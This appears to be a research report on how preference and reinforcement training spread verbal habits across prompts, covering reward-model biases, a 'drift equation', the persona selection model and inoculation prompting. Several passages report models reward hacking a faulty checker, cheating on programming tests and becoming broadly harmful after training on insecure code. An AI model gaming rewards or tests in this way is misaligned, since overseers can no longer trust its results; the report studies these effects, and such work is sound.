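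Newer reward models can prefer short answers to long ones. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics. Each question had a wrong answer, a short correct answer averaging 171 words, and a padded version of the correct answer averaging 477. The oldest model did no better than chance at choosing the short correct answer over the wrong one, but it usually chose the padded correct answer. Several newer models penalised padding, sometimes enough to prefer a short wrong answer to a long correct one. Their developers had chosen training data to remove the preference for length, and seem to have overcorrected.

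When Fein and colleagues added an opening such as "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to correct answers, the five reward models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6 per cent. All five also preferred a blunt wrong answer to a hesitant one.

The same team then tried to remove these preferences. They compared a reward model's internal activity on pairs of texts that differed in one trait, found the average difference, and subtracted that component before the model produced its score. This substantially reduced the preferences about length, hesitancy and the position of an answer. It had much less effect on sycophancy, or on a tendency to favour or penalise text that resembled a particular language model's style. The method might therefore work on a preference for one word but not on a preference for a playful manner.

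A reward model can favour a style because its human raters did, or because it generalised wrongly from their ratings. *BiasReducer* (2026) includes a benchmark that helps to separate these cases. It consists of pairs where one response is at least 1.3 times as long as the other and has at least as much formatting, but the human judge preferred the shorter one. A reward model that scores the longer response higher in these pairs is favouring style despite the judge's preference.

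### Do people prefer the suspect words?

In *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, Juzek and Ward (2025) suspected that preference training explains why chatbots overuse words such as "delve" and "intricate". To test this, they identified overused words and then asked people about them.

For the first part they took 10,000 abstracts of biomedical papers from 2020, before chatbots were widespread, and kept the 9,853 with at least 40 words. They gave the first half of each abstract to two versions of Meta's Llama 3.2-3B and had them continue it. One version was the base model, and the other, Instruct, had been fine-tuned and then trained with *Direct Preference Optimization* (DPO), which uses compared pairs of responses and no separate reward model. The base model wrote about 2.3 million words and Instruct about 2.2 million.

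Instruct used 814 words significantly more often than Base did, and 813 of those more often than the human authors had in the real second halves. The 814 included 28 of 32 words that earlier research had named as typical of chatbots. "Nuanced" had the largest increase, at 8,342 per cent, but Base used it only 0.6 times per million words. That is about one occurrence in the whole collection, so one more in Base's text would have roughly halved the increase. "Radar" was also in the top 20, apparently because a few of the abstracts were about radar.

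For the second part, Juzek and Ward had Instruct write 500 short abstracts from each of 50 sets of keywords. They removed any that contained the 21 most notorious chatbot words, including "delve", because readers might recognise them. They scored each remaining abstract by adding up its suspect words, weighted by how much more Instruct used them than Base did. They then made 30 pairs of abstracts. The abstracts in each pair had the same topic and nearly the same length, but one had a high score and the other a low score (7.2 against 1.7 on average).

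Juzek and Ward recruited 400 people from countries in the Global South, mostly in Africa, because technology companies often hire raters there. Each person saw 20 of the pairs and chose the abstract they preferred. Juzek and Ward excluded 187 people, mostly for failing attention checks, which left 4,039 ratings. The remaining raters preferred the abstract rich in suspect words 52.4 per cent of the time.

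That preference is small, and although it may well be real, this experiment doesn't firmly establish it. The main test gives a p-value below 0.01, but it treats the 4,039 ratings as independent when they come from only 213 people and 30 pairs. Juzek and Ward also fitted a model that allows for this, and report an average of 0.524 with a z-score of 33.2. That z-score measures the distance from zero, but indifference would be 0.5. The same figures imply a standard error of about 0.016, so the average is only 1.5 standard errors above indifference, and the 95 per cent interval runs from about 49.3 to 55.5 per cent.

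The abstracts in each of the 30 pairs also differed in many words at once, and perhaps in sentence structure, so the result can't be attributed to any one word. The word "nuanced" even seems to have counted against the abstracts that used it. Raters chose the high-scoring abstract only 46.6 per cent of the time when it contained "nuanced", compared with 54.5 per cent in the other pairs. Juzek and Ward noticed this after the fact and suggest that the word may have stood out to raters.

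The first part has a different weakness, since Base and Instruct differ in more than preference training. Juzek and Ward argue that none of the other differences is known to cause overuse of words. But *The One-Word Census* (2026) has since traced one case of overuse to supervised fine-tuning in OLMo 3.1 32B, an open model with a published checkpoint for every training stage. Asked 200 times to "pick a word", the base model never chose "serendipity". After supervised fine-tuning it became the top choice, at 14 per cent. DPO then reduced it to 7 per cent and reinforcement learning to 2 per cent. Comparing only the first and last checkpoints would have shown a small rise and pointed to the wrong stage.

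Other comparisons don't settle the matter. Mahapatra compared four base models with their tuned versions, found no significant difference in how far their style departed from the baseline, and concluded that preference training does not make chatbot style worse. But even a thirteenfold increase in one of those pairs was not significant under the test used, so the test could hardly have detected a smaller one. *Not X, but When* (2026) measured a writing tic in Mandarin. Commercial models used it 2.38 to 8.68 times per 10,000 characters, against 0.942 in human text. Of 12 small open checkpoints, most of them tuned, ten stayed below 0.5. Fine-tuning and preference training evidently don't produce that tic by themselves, so it probably comes from something specific to how the commercial developers trained their models.

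### From a slight preference to a common habit

If the 52.4 per cent is right, it could still matter a great deal. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the corresponding reward gap is the logarithm of the odds:

ln(0.524 / 0.476) ≈ 0.096

In the ideal solution, training multiplies the odds of the preferred kind of text by exp(0.096 / β). The table starts from a feature that appears in 0.1 per cent of responses.

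| β | Odds multiplied by | New share of responses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 0.11% |
| 0.1 | 2.6 | 0.26% |
| 0.05 | 6.8 | 0.68% |
| 0.02 | 122 | 11% |

So a preference that no single rater would notice can make a feature nearly seven times as common at β = 0.05. The same calculation magnifies the uncertainty, and over the wider interval for Juzek and Ward's result, the multiplier at that β ranges from about 0.6 to about 80. The multiplier also applies to all the suspect words together. If five words shared the gap equally, each would become only about 1.5 times as common.

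Converting an average win rate into a reward gap can also give the wrong sign. Shapira and colleagues show that the gap's sign depends on the average log-odds over pairs, which a few very lopsided pairs can dominate. Suppose people choose the wordier text 60 per cent of the time in nine pairs out of ten, and 1 per cent of the time in the tenth. The wordier text wins 54 per cent of comparisons overall, but its average reward gap is about −0.09, so training would make wordy text rarer.

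"Nuanced" doesn't fit the calculation. A win rate of 46.6 per cent implies a gap of about −0.14, which at β = 0.05 should have cut the word's odds by a factor of 15, but Instruct uses it over 80 times as often as Base. Raters may have turned against the word since learning to associate it with chatbots, in which case raters recruited now cannot reproduce the preferences that trained the model. Or, as with "serendipity", the word may have become common at some other stage of training.

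## How a rewarded habit reaches prompts where it earned nothing

OpenAI saw creature words become more common even in samples without the Nerdy system prompt. In the ideal solution to the penalised training objective, a reward that applies only under that prompt changes only the answers given under it. If the Nerdy reward caused this increase, it did so through the weights that all prompts share.

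A training step that makes barnacles more likely in the Sailor company's Sailor answers also changes their probability everywhere else, if only slightly. The direction and size of that change depend on how the model uses the weights that the step updated.

### The drift equation

There is an exact expression for this effect, provided that training follows the gradient of the average reward in very small steps and has no KL penalty. Tomihari (2026), in *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models*, derived a form of it for reinforcement learning, building on earlier work about fine-tuning. Li and colleagues write it as

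d/dt log π(y | x) = (1/N) × Σ over x′ of Cov[ r(x′, y′), K((x, y), (x′, y′)) ]

The symbols have the following meanings:

- x is the prompt of interest, such as a default prompt, and y is one possible response to it.
- π(y | x) is the probability that the policy gives that response. The left side is the rate at which the logarithm of this probability changes over training time t.
- N is the number of training prompts, and x′ stands for each of them in turn.
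- y′ is a response that the policy generates for x′, and r(x′, y′) is its reward.
- Cov is the covariance over the policy's responses to x′. It is positive if responses with a higher reward also tend to have a higher K.
- K is the *gradient similarity* of the two responses, the inner product of the gradient of log π(y | x) and the gradient of log π(y′ | x′). It is positive if changing the weights to make y′ more likely also makes y more likely, negative if it makes y less likely, and zero if it has no effect on y.

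The derivation is short. A training step moves the weights in the direction of reward × gradient of log π(y′ | x′), averaged over prompts and responses. The effect on log π(y | x) is the inner product of that movement with the gradient of log π(y | x), which gives the average of reward × K. This average equals a covariance because the gradient of log π averages to zero over the policy's own responses. (The probabilities must always add up to one, so the responses can't all become more likely at once.)

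For a verbal habit, the equation becomes simpler. Suppose K depends only on whether y′ contains the word. If p′ is the share of responses to x′ that contain it, then prompt x′ contributes

p′ × (1 − p′) × (mean reward with the word − mean reward without it) × (K with the word − K without it)

The first three factors make up the push that a word receives on its own prompt, as described in the explanation of the update rule at the start of this report. The last factor determines how much of that push reaches prompt x. So a reward can make the word "barnacles" more likely in a default answer that no grader scored, as long as the Sailor reward favours the word and the model produces it in a similar way under both prompts.

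### Why a word can spread between unlike contexts

Part of K comes from the model's final layer, whose effect is fairly easy to see. Before choosing a token, the model converts the text so far into a long list of numbers, its *feature vector*. The final layer stores another vector for each token in the vocabulary. A token's score is the inner product of its vector and the feature vector, and a higher score means a higher probability.

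Suppose a well-rewarded Sailor answer contains the word "barnacles", which we treat as a single token. The update adds a small multiple of the feature vector at that point in the answer to the stored vector for "barnacles". This changes the score of "barnacles" in any other text in proportion to the inner product of that text's feature vector with the Sailor one. If the two vectors point in similar directions, the score rises there too.

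Tomihari measured the similarity of these vectors in two small open models, using pairs of unrelated samples. The average was 0.606 in Pythia-2.8B and 0.656 in Qwen2.5-3B, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. The lowest values, 0.247 and 0.042, were also positive. If two feature vectors have equal length and a similarity of 0.6, the word's score rises 60 per cent as much in the unrewarded context as in the rewarded one.

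Tomihari also proves that if these inner products are never negative, the final-layer part of a rewarded update raises the produced token more than any other, whatever the context. So this part of training pushes "barnacles" up in answers about tax as well as in answers about the sea.

The word "barnacles" won't necessarily start appearing in tax advice, because the update multiplies its existing probability, and doubling one in a billion makes no practical difference. Poorly rewarded answers also make their words less likely in the same way, so only words that go with higher rewards become more likely overall. The earlier layers contribute the rest of K, and they can respond much more selectively to context. Tomihari used the result to explain why reinforcement learning makes a model's output less varied, but did not test whether habits move from one system prompt to another.

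### An experiment with 64 multiplication questions

Li and colleagues tested whether prompts affect one another through shared weights. Their model had 101,706 weights, few enough that they could calculate every probability exactly. The 64 prompts each asked it to multiply two numbers from 2 to 9, and it could give any answer from "00" to "99". After initial imitation training, it answered correctly 44.1 per cent of the time.

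They then trained it by reinforcement learning with a faulty checker. For each question, the checker accepted the correct answer and one particular wrong answer. In one version of the experiment, every question had its own accepted wrong answer. In another, all 64 questions shared the same one, such as "97". Several other versions fell in between. The checker accepted one wrong answer per question in every version, so its error rate stayed the same.

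The experiment measured the *hack fraction*, the probability that an accepted answer is the wrong one, averaged over questions. It started at about 0.128. The ideal solution would keep it at that level, because the correct answer and the accepted wrong answer earn the same reward. After training, it averaged 0.025 when each question had its own accepted wrong answer and 0.160 when all 64 questions shared one. The share of correct answers was 97.4 per cent and 84.0 per cent, respectively.

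The drift equation explains the direction of this difference. When only one question accepts "97", the other 63 give it no reward, so their updates make it less likely. The model uses the same weights for every question, so those updates also make "97" less likely on the question that accepts it. When all 64 accept it, every question's update makes it more likely.

To test whether shared weights were responsible, Li and colleagues gave each question its own copy of the network. The copies began with identical weights and trained for the same number of steps. In the single network, the hack fraction rose by an average of 0.021 each time the number of questions sharing a wrong answer doubled. With separate copies, it rose by 0.0019, and the 95 per cent interval included zero. This is strong evidence because the two setups differed only in whether the questions shared weights.

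The effect on any one wrong answer depended heavily on the step size, which sets how far each update moves the weights. The table shows the average change in the hack fraction over ten runs with the Adam optimiser.

| Step size | Each question has its own wrong answer | All 64 share one wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0003 | −0.103 | −0.051 |
| 0.001 | −0.102 | +0.028 |
| 0.003 | −0.098 | +0.600 |
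| 0.01 | +0.210 | +0.869 |

The hack fraction is higher in the right-hand column at every step size, but it rises from its starting value at some step sizes and falls at others. The figure of 0.160 comes from a step size of 0.001 and is quite uncertain, with a standard error of 0.050. The median of those ten runs was 0.11, below the starting value. At 0.003, all ten runs ended above the starting value. Someone who tested only the smallest step size would conclude that training suppresses a shared error, while someone who tested only 0.003 would conclude that training greatly amplifies it.

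The experiment also differs greatly from the goblin case. Its answers are two digits long, so they have no style, and Li and colleagues planted the wrong answers in the imitation examples. The hack fraction counts only wrong answers that are rewarded on the same question, so it never measures a habit on a prompt where the habit earned nothing. The result shows that prompts can influence one another through shared weights, but not that a style would spread from one personality to the rest of a large model.

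One of their measurements suggests which habits might spread most easily. When all 64 questions accepted the same wrong answer, the gradients for that answer had an average similarity of 0.29 between questions, on the same scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.03 for correct answers. A correct product depends on the two numbers in the question, while "97" can serve as the wrong answer to every question. A creature metaphor that would fit almost any explanation of a software bug may resemble "97" in this way, and so may spread more easily than the technical content around it.

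### A model with one shared and one Sailor-only parameter

A model with only two parameters shows how much transfer to expect. Let s affect the word "barnacles" in every answer, and let k affect it only when the Sailor prompt is present:

log(rate under Sailor) = a + s + k

log(rate elsewhere) = b + s

The constants a and b set the starting rates, and s and k both begin at zero. The reward applies only under Sailor. Raising s by a small amount has the same effect on Sailor answers as raising k by that amount, so the training step raises both equally, even though one of them affects only Sailor answers.

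When s and k have each reached 0.69, the logarithm of 2, the word is four times as common under Sailor as it was before training, and twice as common elsewhere. If it began in 2 per cent of Sailor answers and 0.1 per cent of others, it now appears in 8 per cent and 0.2 per cent. The word has become twice as common in default answers even though training never scored any of them.

The general rule is

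rise elsewhere = (rise under Sailor)^f

where f is the gradient similarity between a Sailor answer and a default answer, divided by the similarity between two Sailor answers. With one shared and one Sailor-only parameter, f is 1/2, and the square root of 4 is 2. If there were nine shared parameters for every Sailor-only one, f would be 0.9, and a fourfold rise under Sailor would come with a 3.5-fold rise elsewhere.

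Equal relative rises therefore require f to be close to 1. OpenAI compared training samples with and without the Nerdy prompt. If the Nerdy reward really raised the rate of creature words by nearly the same proportion in both, then, surprisingly, the model learned almost nothing about those words that was specific to Nerdy. Nerdy answers would still mention goblins far more often, but only because they already did before the reward.

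A large model probably uses most of the same weights to produce a metaphor under any system prompt, and only a few weights may respond specifically to the Nerdy prompt.

But the production figures for GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 imply much smaller values of f. If the Nerdy reward caused both the 39.8-fold rise under Nerdy and the 1.64-fold rise under Default, f would be log(1.64) / log(39.8), or about 0.13. The same calculation gives 0.35 for Friendly and 0.58 for Quirky. For Efficient and Professional, f would be negative because mentions fell. Comparing finished models can't measure gradient similarity directly, but these values suggest that a substantial part of the learning was specific to Nerdy, or that some other part of training suppressed goblin mentions outside Nerdy.

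### When other rewards resist the spread

Whether default prompts resist the spread of a word depends on what is rewarded on those prompts. This follows from the drift equation, though Li and colleagues did not test it on style.

Suppose default answers go to a grader that checks only facts. Answers with and without barnacles then score the same on average, so the reward gap is zero and those prompts contribute nothing to the change in the word's probability, even if they make up 99 per cent of the training data. Ordinary training of this kind would not keep a Sailor habit in check. For example, a program that verifies answers to mathematics problems doesn't lower the score of a correct solution for including a barnacle joke.

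If the default grader penalises barnacles, the reward gap is negative, and training on default prompts pushes the shared parameter down. This makes the word less common under Sailor as well as under default prompts. The Sailor-only parameter is unaffected and continues to rise. The next table shows the results for the two-parameter model if training continues until k reaches 0.69 and the strength of each push stays constant.

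| Downward push from default prompts, relative to the upward push from Sailor | Rate under Sailor multiplied by | Rate elsewhere multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 2 |
| Half as strong | 2.8 | 1.4 |
| Equally strong | 2 | 1 |
| 1.5 times as strong | 1.4 | 0.7 |

If the pushes are equal, the habit stays entirely within the Sailor personality, but if the downward push is stronger, the word becomes rarer elsewhere than it was before training. The fall in goblin mentions under Efficient and Professional would fit this pattern if OpenAI trained those personalities with rewards for brevity or formality. OpenAI has described only the Nerdy reward, so this is a guess.

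Li and colleagues observed such a downward push in a separate experiment where they kept the starting model the same. That model gave one particular wrong answer about equally often on all 64 questions. When the answer earned a full reward on half of the questions, the single network suppressed it much more than policies with separate parameters for each question did. Training on the questions where the answer was rejected was enough to reduce it even on those where it was rewarded.

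However, a penalty has little effect while the habit is rare, because its push is proportional to p′ × (1 − p′). If barnacles appear in 2 per cent of Sailor answers and gain one point, each Sailor prompt contributes a push of about 0.02. If they appear in 0.1 per cent of default answers and lose one point, each default prompt contributes about −0.001. If gradient similarity is the same for every pair of prompts, about 20 default prompts are needed to cancel the push from one Sailor prompt. Once the Sailor rate reaches 20 per cent and the default rate 0.2 per cent, about 80 are needed.

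The grader can penalise a tic only when it appears in a sampled answer. If barnacles appear in 0.1 per cent of answers to default prompts, and each prompt gets eight rollouts, over 99 per cent of these prompts produce no answer with barnacles to penalise. A tic could therefore become fairly common before the penalty has much effect.

The KL penalty can also resist the spread, if developers use it and include default prompts in the training. Once barnacle answers are twice as likely as in the reference model, the penalty subtracts β × log 2 from the reward for each one, or about 0.07 points at β = 0.1. The penalty grows as the word spreads further, but it also applies to useful changes. When every multiplication question had its own wrong answer, Li and colleagues found that raising β from zero to 0.3 returned the hack fraction to its starting value but also reduced the share of correct answers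 from 97.8 to 82.1 per cent.

### Training as a change of character

The drift equation describes transfer in terms of weights and gradients. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, describe it in terms of the character the model plays. They argue that pretraining teaches a model to imitate many kinds of people and fictional characters, because it has to predict what each of them would write next. Later training refines one character, which they call the Assistant, and users mostly interact with that character.

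To predict what a training example will do, they recommend asking "What sort of character would say y in response to x?" Training on the example should make the Assistant more like that character, even in unrelated situations. For example, giving a high reward to a sailor's joke may make the Assistant more like a sailor when it isn't telling jokes.

The strictest version of this idea treats training as updating on evidence by Bayes' theorem. Suppose the Assistant is either a character who is always salty or a plain speaker who plays a sailor when asked, and the model initially gives the salty character a 10 per cent probability. Under the Sailor prompt, the salty character mentions barnacles in 3 per cent of answers and the plain speaker in 2 per cent. One answer that mentions barnacles therefore multiplies the odds of the salty character by 1.5 and raises its probability to 14 per cent.

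The same joke is much stronger evidence for the salty character if it appears without the Sailor prompt. Suppose the salty character makes it in 2 per cent of default answers and the plain speaker in 0.05 per cent. The joke then multiplies the odds by 40 and raises the probability of the salty character to 82 per cent. Ten rewarded Sailor answers would also multiply the odds by about 58, and raise the probability to 87 per cent, if training treated them as independent evidence. Under this account, a habit can therefore spread even when it is rewarded under only one prompt. Marks and colleagues regard this strict version as somewhat too strong for the evidence.

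Some of the evidence for the broader account comes from surprising fine-tuning results. In the best-known example, models trained to write insecure code in response to ordinary programming requests began to express a wish to harm people, which the training examples never mentioned. A character who plants security flaws in other people's software is more likely to be malicious in general. In another example, closer to a verbal tic, training a model to use archaic names for birds led it to state that the United States has 38 states, as it did in the 1880s. The bird names suggested a nineteenth-century writer, and the model adopted other beliefs such a writer would hold.

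Marks and colleagues describe work on GPT-4o that found an internal "toxic persona" feature, which was more active in versions that fine-tuning had made broadly harmful. Strengthening the feature increased the harmful behaviour, and weakening it reduced it. The feature was also active on quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary text, so fine-tuning seems to have used something the model had already learned.

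Other researchers found directions in a model's internal activity that correspond to traits such as sycophancy. Both system prompts and training data could move the model along the same direction. This suggests that, in the goblin case, the Nerdy prompt might strengthen an internal feature for whimsy while the prompt is present, and the Nerdy reward might strengthen it permanently. Nobody has published measurements of this in the GPT-5 models.

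Marks and colleagues warn that researchers may find features from pretraining easier to interpret than features a model learns later. The interpretability evidence could therefore make characters look more important than they are.

### Reinforcement learning and style outside the training task

Most of those examples come from supervised fine-tuning, while OpenAI's explanation of the goblins begins with reinforcement learning. Jiao, Kozlowski and Evans describe a more direct case in *Narrow RL Induces Broad Behavior Changes in LLMs*. They rewarded a model for its payoff in the iterated Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which two players repeatedly choose whether to cooperate or betray each other. The model learned to betray its cooperative opponent.

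They then tested the model on tasks outside its training, including a narcissism questionnaire, a measure of how much someone values other people's outcomes, and the Dictator Game, in which one player decides how to divide a sum of money. The model was consistently more selfish and individualistic than before training.

The persona account predicts this, since someone who betrays a cooperative partner is probably selfish elsewhere. But the Dictator Game also resembles the training task, since both require a choice between one's own gain and another player's. The change could therefore spread through shared weights without any general shift in character. The questionnaire is better evidence for such a shift because the model has to describe itself rather than make a choice in a game.

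In a larger test at OpenAI, described in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues trained two models on identical data for the first 95 per cent of the computing effort. For the last 5 per cent, one model received more of the standard data, and the other received health conversations with rewards for good conduct, such as honesty about uncertain claims. The model trained on the health conversations did better on 17 evaluations unrelated to health, including tests of deception and of cheating on programming tasks.

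This is unusually good evidence of transfer from reinforcement learning, because the comparison model had the same amount of training without the special data. The comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of the reward, since the two models also saw different conversations in that last 5 per cent. Honesty is also a much broader trait than a favourite word. Honest answers about medicine and code have a good deal in common, but there is no obvious reason for the word "goblin" to appear in both.

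Style alone can also affect a model's opinions, at least in fine-tuning. In an experiment on GPT-4.1, the smaller model GPT-4o-mini rewrote 848 excerpts from an essay on evolution by the nineteenth-century naturalist Alfred Russel Wallace in the style of Donald Trump's tweets. GPT-4o-mini also rated nearly all of the rewritten texts as politically neutral. After fine-tuning on them, GPT-4.1 gave significantly more authoritarian answers on a political compass test. The effect was smaller when half of the training texts kept Wallace's original wording.

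On the persona account, the model took on more of the character whose style it had learned. But this style belongs to a very famous person with well-known views. A fondness for goblins suggests a much vaguer character, perhaps a fantasy enthusiast or a playful programmer, so its effect on anything other than goblins could be far weaker. GPT-4o-mini may also have missed political hints in the texts, particularly because it had written them.

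### Where the predictions differ

The two accounts can both be true, because a change of character has to happen through changes to the weights. Under the persona account, K in the drift equation should be large when the same sort of character would give both responses. The equation itself allows any pattern of similarities. Li and colleagues' multiplication model shows that prompts can influence one another without a character, since a network that produces only two-digit numbers presumably has none.

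The two explanations differ most clearly on related traits. If the Sailor reward makes the Assistant more of a sailor, default answers should mention barnacles more often, but they should also contain more talk of tides and storms, more good-humoured boasting, and perhaps claims to have been at sea, even if the reward didn't favour these traits. If the final layer has only learned to give "barnacles" a higher score, the word could spread without them.

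OpenAI describes the reward as favouring metaphors with creatures in general, so the other creature words it identified as tics, such as "raccoon" and "troll", may have spread for the same reason as "goblin". They are therefore weak evidence for a change of character. Puns or exclamation marks would be better evidence, if the audit showed that the reward did not favour them within Nerdy answers. If they became more common on default prompts, that would suggest that the whole playful manner had spread. OpenAI has not published such counts.

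Jagadeesh and colleagues looked on a larger scale for traits that move together. They compared OpenAI models from o3 to GPT-5.5 on a large set of alignment tests and measured how strongly the scores on each pair of tests were correlated. The average correlation was 0.107, where 1 means perfect agreement, which is weak but clearly more than chance would produce. The single pattern that best summarised the scores explained 28.2 per cent of the variation, compared with 15.3 to 20.8 per cent in shuffled data.

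So good conduct seems to have a common component, but most of the variation is specific to particular tests. The common component may also have a simpler cause than character, since newer models tend to be more capable and have more safety training, which could raise many scores together.

A habit can also spread without much change in a model's character. Reinforcement learning taught two open models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120b, to cheat often on programming tasks. They also cheated more on some unfamiliar tasks, mostly ones that resembled their training, but their results on tests of personality and harmful conduct hardly changed. Both models did become broadly misaligned after supervised fine-tuning on bad behaviour, so they were capable of the wider change. The cheating seems to have spread more because the tasks were similar than because the models' character had changed.

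The accounts also differ on text that the Assistant isn't supposed to be writing. A change in its character should appear in its own answers on any subject but have little effect when the model continues a novel or writes the user's side of a conversation. Changes to shared weights could affect all of these. Marks and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 continue a user's message that promised one of two tasks depending on a coin flip. In one example, heads meant a probability problem and tails meant a request for help with poisoning a city's water. The model wrote "heads" 88 per cent of the time and "tails" 1 per cent. Across many such examples, the corresponding pretrained model gave the two results roughly equal probability. Training on the Assistant's answers had evidently also changed what the model wrote as the user.

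Habits that reveal nothing about a character would be another useful test. A reward might accidentally favour a semicolon in the third sentence of every answer. The persona account gives little reason to expect this habit to spread, because no familiar sort of person writes that way. Under the drift equation, it could spread as easily as goblins do if the gradients are similar enough. Marks and colleagues mention a real oddity of this kind: Claude Haiku 4.5 had a strong tendency to answer "No" to simple yes-or-no arithmetic questions. Asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, it first said no and then corrected itself. They suggest that the model was trying to portray the Assistant and failing. That may be right, but if the persona account can explain both lifelike behaviour and its absence, it is difficult to test with such examples.

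Under the persona account, a habit should transfer less if the system prompt during training explicitly asks for it. If the prompt asks for goblins, mentioning one shows only that the Assistant follows instructions. This is the idea behind *inoculation prompts*. The published part of the Nerdy prompt doesn't ask for goblins, so a goblin in a Nerdy answer would still be some evidence of a character who likes them. Under the drift equation alone, adding the request could increase or reduce transfer, depending on how it changes the gradients.

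## When a trait stays with the prompt it was trained under

Shared weights allow a habit to spread, but researchers have trained models to show a trait under one prompt and found little of it under others. Most of these experiments use *inoculation prompting*, in which developers add an instruction to show an unwanted trait to the training examples, then leave that instruction out when people use the model.

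### Spanish answers in capital letters

Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on school mathematics questions from GSM8K, with answers that a language model had rewritten in Spanish and in all capital letters. They tested it on 100 prompts from UltraChat, a collection of general conversations. After ordinary fine-tuning, the model answered these prompts in capitalised Spanish too.

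They then repeated the training with the same questions and answers, but with "You always speak in Spanish." as the system prompt. Tested without that prompt, the model almost never answered in Spanish, though it still often used capitals. When the training prompt was "You always capitalize your responses." instead, the model kept the Spanish and dropped the capitals. Every training example had both traits, so the system prompt used in training determined which one spread.

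Spanish and capitalisation didn't always separate cleanly. In GPT-4.1, the Spanish instruction also weakened capitalisation, and Tan and colleagues don't know why. In Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, the result depended on the wording of the test prompt. After training with the Spanish instruction, the model gave capitalised English answers 35 per cent of the time under "You are a helpful assistant." and 75 per cent of the time when that prompt also said "Be concise."

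In another experiment, half of the training answers were in Spanish and half in French. GPT-4.1 then answered new prompts in Spanish about 60 per cent of the time and in French about 40 per cent. When the Spanish answers came with an instruction to speak Spanish and the French answers came with no instruction, the model reliably answered in French. When only the French answers came with an instruction to speak French, it answered in Spanish.

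### Does the instruction have to describe the trait?

Tan and colleagues compared several instructions on models trained to write insecure code, which often become hostile on unrelated subjects. Two instructions largely prevented the hostility. One described the assistant as malicious and evil, and the other described its code as often having subtle errors. A placebo that closely resembled the second instruction but did not mention errors didn't work, and neither did a meaningless string of characters. The researchers concluded that the instruction has to describe the trait.

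That conclusion now looks too strong. Riché and Warncke, in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, examined seven inoculation setups and found that even an arbitrary prompt, if its wording stays fixed throughout training, can keep a trait from spreading. The model learns to show the trait only when that prompt is present, which they call *conditionalization*. Varying the wording can bring wanted traits back at test time, but often brings back unwanted ones too. Some of the benefit of inoculation therefore comes from the fixed wording, but the share depends so strongly on the setup that they can't give an exact figure.

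Describing the trait in the training prompt seems to help confine it to that prompt. In *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining*, prompts that elicited the trait worked better than placebos, and strong inoculation of three models reduced their rate of broadly harmful answers from about 7 per cent to 0.3 per cent or less.

### Why a requested trait teaches the model less

Tan and colleagues propose that training on a trait changes the model less when the prompt requests it, because the request already makes the trait more likely. The mathematics of fine-tuning makes this plausible. Each step raises the score of the next token in the example in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gave that token.

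Suppose the model gives a probability of 0.01 to starting its answer in Spanish. Training then pushes it towards Spanish with a strength of 0.99, which is one minus that probability. If an instruction to speak Spanish raises the probability to 0.95, the push is only 0.05. The instruction does not mention capital letters, so they remain as unlikely as before and the model still learns to use them.

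If this is right, an instruction that elicits the trait more strongly before training should suppress it more afterwards. *Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025), a separate paper with the same main title, tested this on several unwanted behaviours, including cheating on programming tests and insulting people. In four of five cases, the correlation between elicitation before training and suppression afterwards was between 0.57 and 0.90. The fifth case fits the explanation less well. None of the instructions made the Qwen 2 base model cheat before training, yet instructions to cheat still suppressed cheating much better than unrelated ones. The model had not yet learned to follow instructions, so perhaps the instructions to cheat began to elicit cheating only during training.

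A prompt can also keep a trait from spreading without naming it, if the model already associates the two. Tan and colleagues taught Qwen2.5-7B to speak German when told "You are Alice" and Spanish when told "You are Bob". They then trained it on more German answers. When these answers came with the prompt "You are a helpful assistant", the model began to speak German even as Bob, but when they came with "You are Alice", it continued to speak Spanish as Bob. Without the first stage of training, the Alice prompt did not stop German from spreading. In a similar experiment where Alice spoke in capitals, the Alice prompt had a weaker effect.

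### The carry-over model

Wichers and colleagues put the idea into a formula:

change on default prompts = k × (level in the training answers − level the training prompt already elicits)

The term in brackets is how much the trait still has to change under the training prompt, assuming that training brings it to the level in the examples. The *carry-over factor* k is the fraction of that change that also appears without the prompt, so k is 1 if all of it carries over and 0 if none does.

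Suppose a judge rates playfulness from 0 to 100. The training answers average 80, the untrained model averages 20 on default prompts, and k is 0.9.

| Training prompt | Level it elicits before training | Left to learn | Default level after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated to playfulness | 20 | 60 | 74 |
| Asks for a light touch | 50 | 30 | 47 |
| Asks for a playful answer | 75 | 5 | 24.5 |
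| Asks for extreme playfulness | 90 | −10 | 11 |

In the last row, the prompt makes the model more playful than the examples, so training reduces the trait and leaves the default answers less playful than before. In *Inoculation prompting*, an online discussion of the work, a project member similarly explains that the prompt makes the model behave worse than the training data, so training creates no pressure to strengthen the bad behaviour.

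To estimate k, Wichers and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 mini on answers with two deliberate traits, such as playfulness and brevity. They measured eight traits in each of four combinations of training answers and instruction. Across the 32 measurements, k was close to 1, and slightly lower when the change was large. Almost everything the model learned under the instruction therefore carried over, and inoculation worked because the instruction left the model little to learn. In conditionalization, by contrast, the model does learn the trait, but k is small.

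The instruction can also suppress traits that tend to accompany the one it names. Asking for brevity kept the model from learning brevity, but it still learned nearly all of the playfulness. But in a run meant to teach empathy without playfulness, asking for playful answers kept the model from learning either trait, because playful answers also tend to be empathetic.

Wichers and colleagues warn that the value of k depends on the scale. This matters a great deal for rare words. In the two-parameter Sailor example, mentions of barnacles rose by 6 percentage points under the Sailor prompt but by only 0.1 points elsewhere. Measured in percentage points, k is about 0.02, even though the word became twice as common in default answers. A k near 1 for playfulness scores therefore doesn't predict how far a word like "goblin" will spread.

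### Why the Nerdy prompt didn't contain the goblins

OpenAI rewarded playful answers under a prompt that asked for playfulness, but the use of creature words also rose without that prompt. This seems to conflict with the inoculation results, although the use of these words rose much more under the Nerdy personality than under the default one, which suggests that the spread was partly contained.

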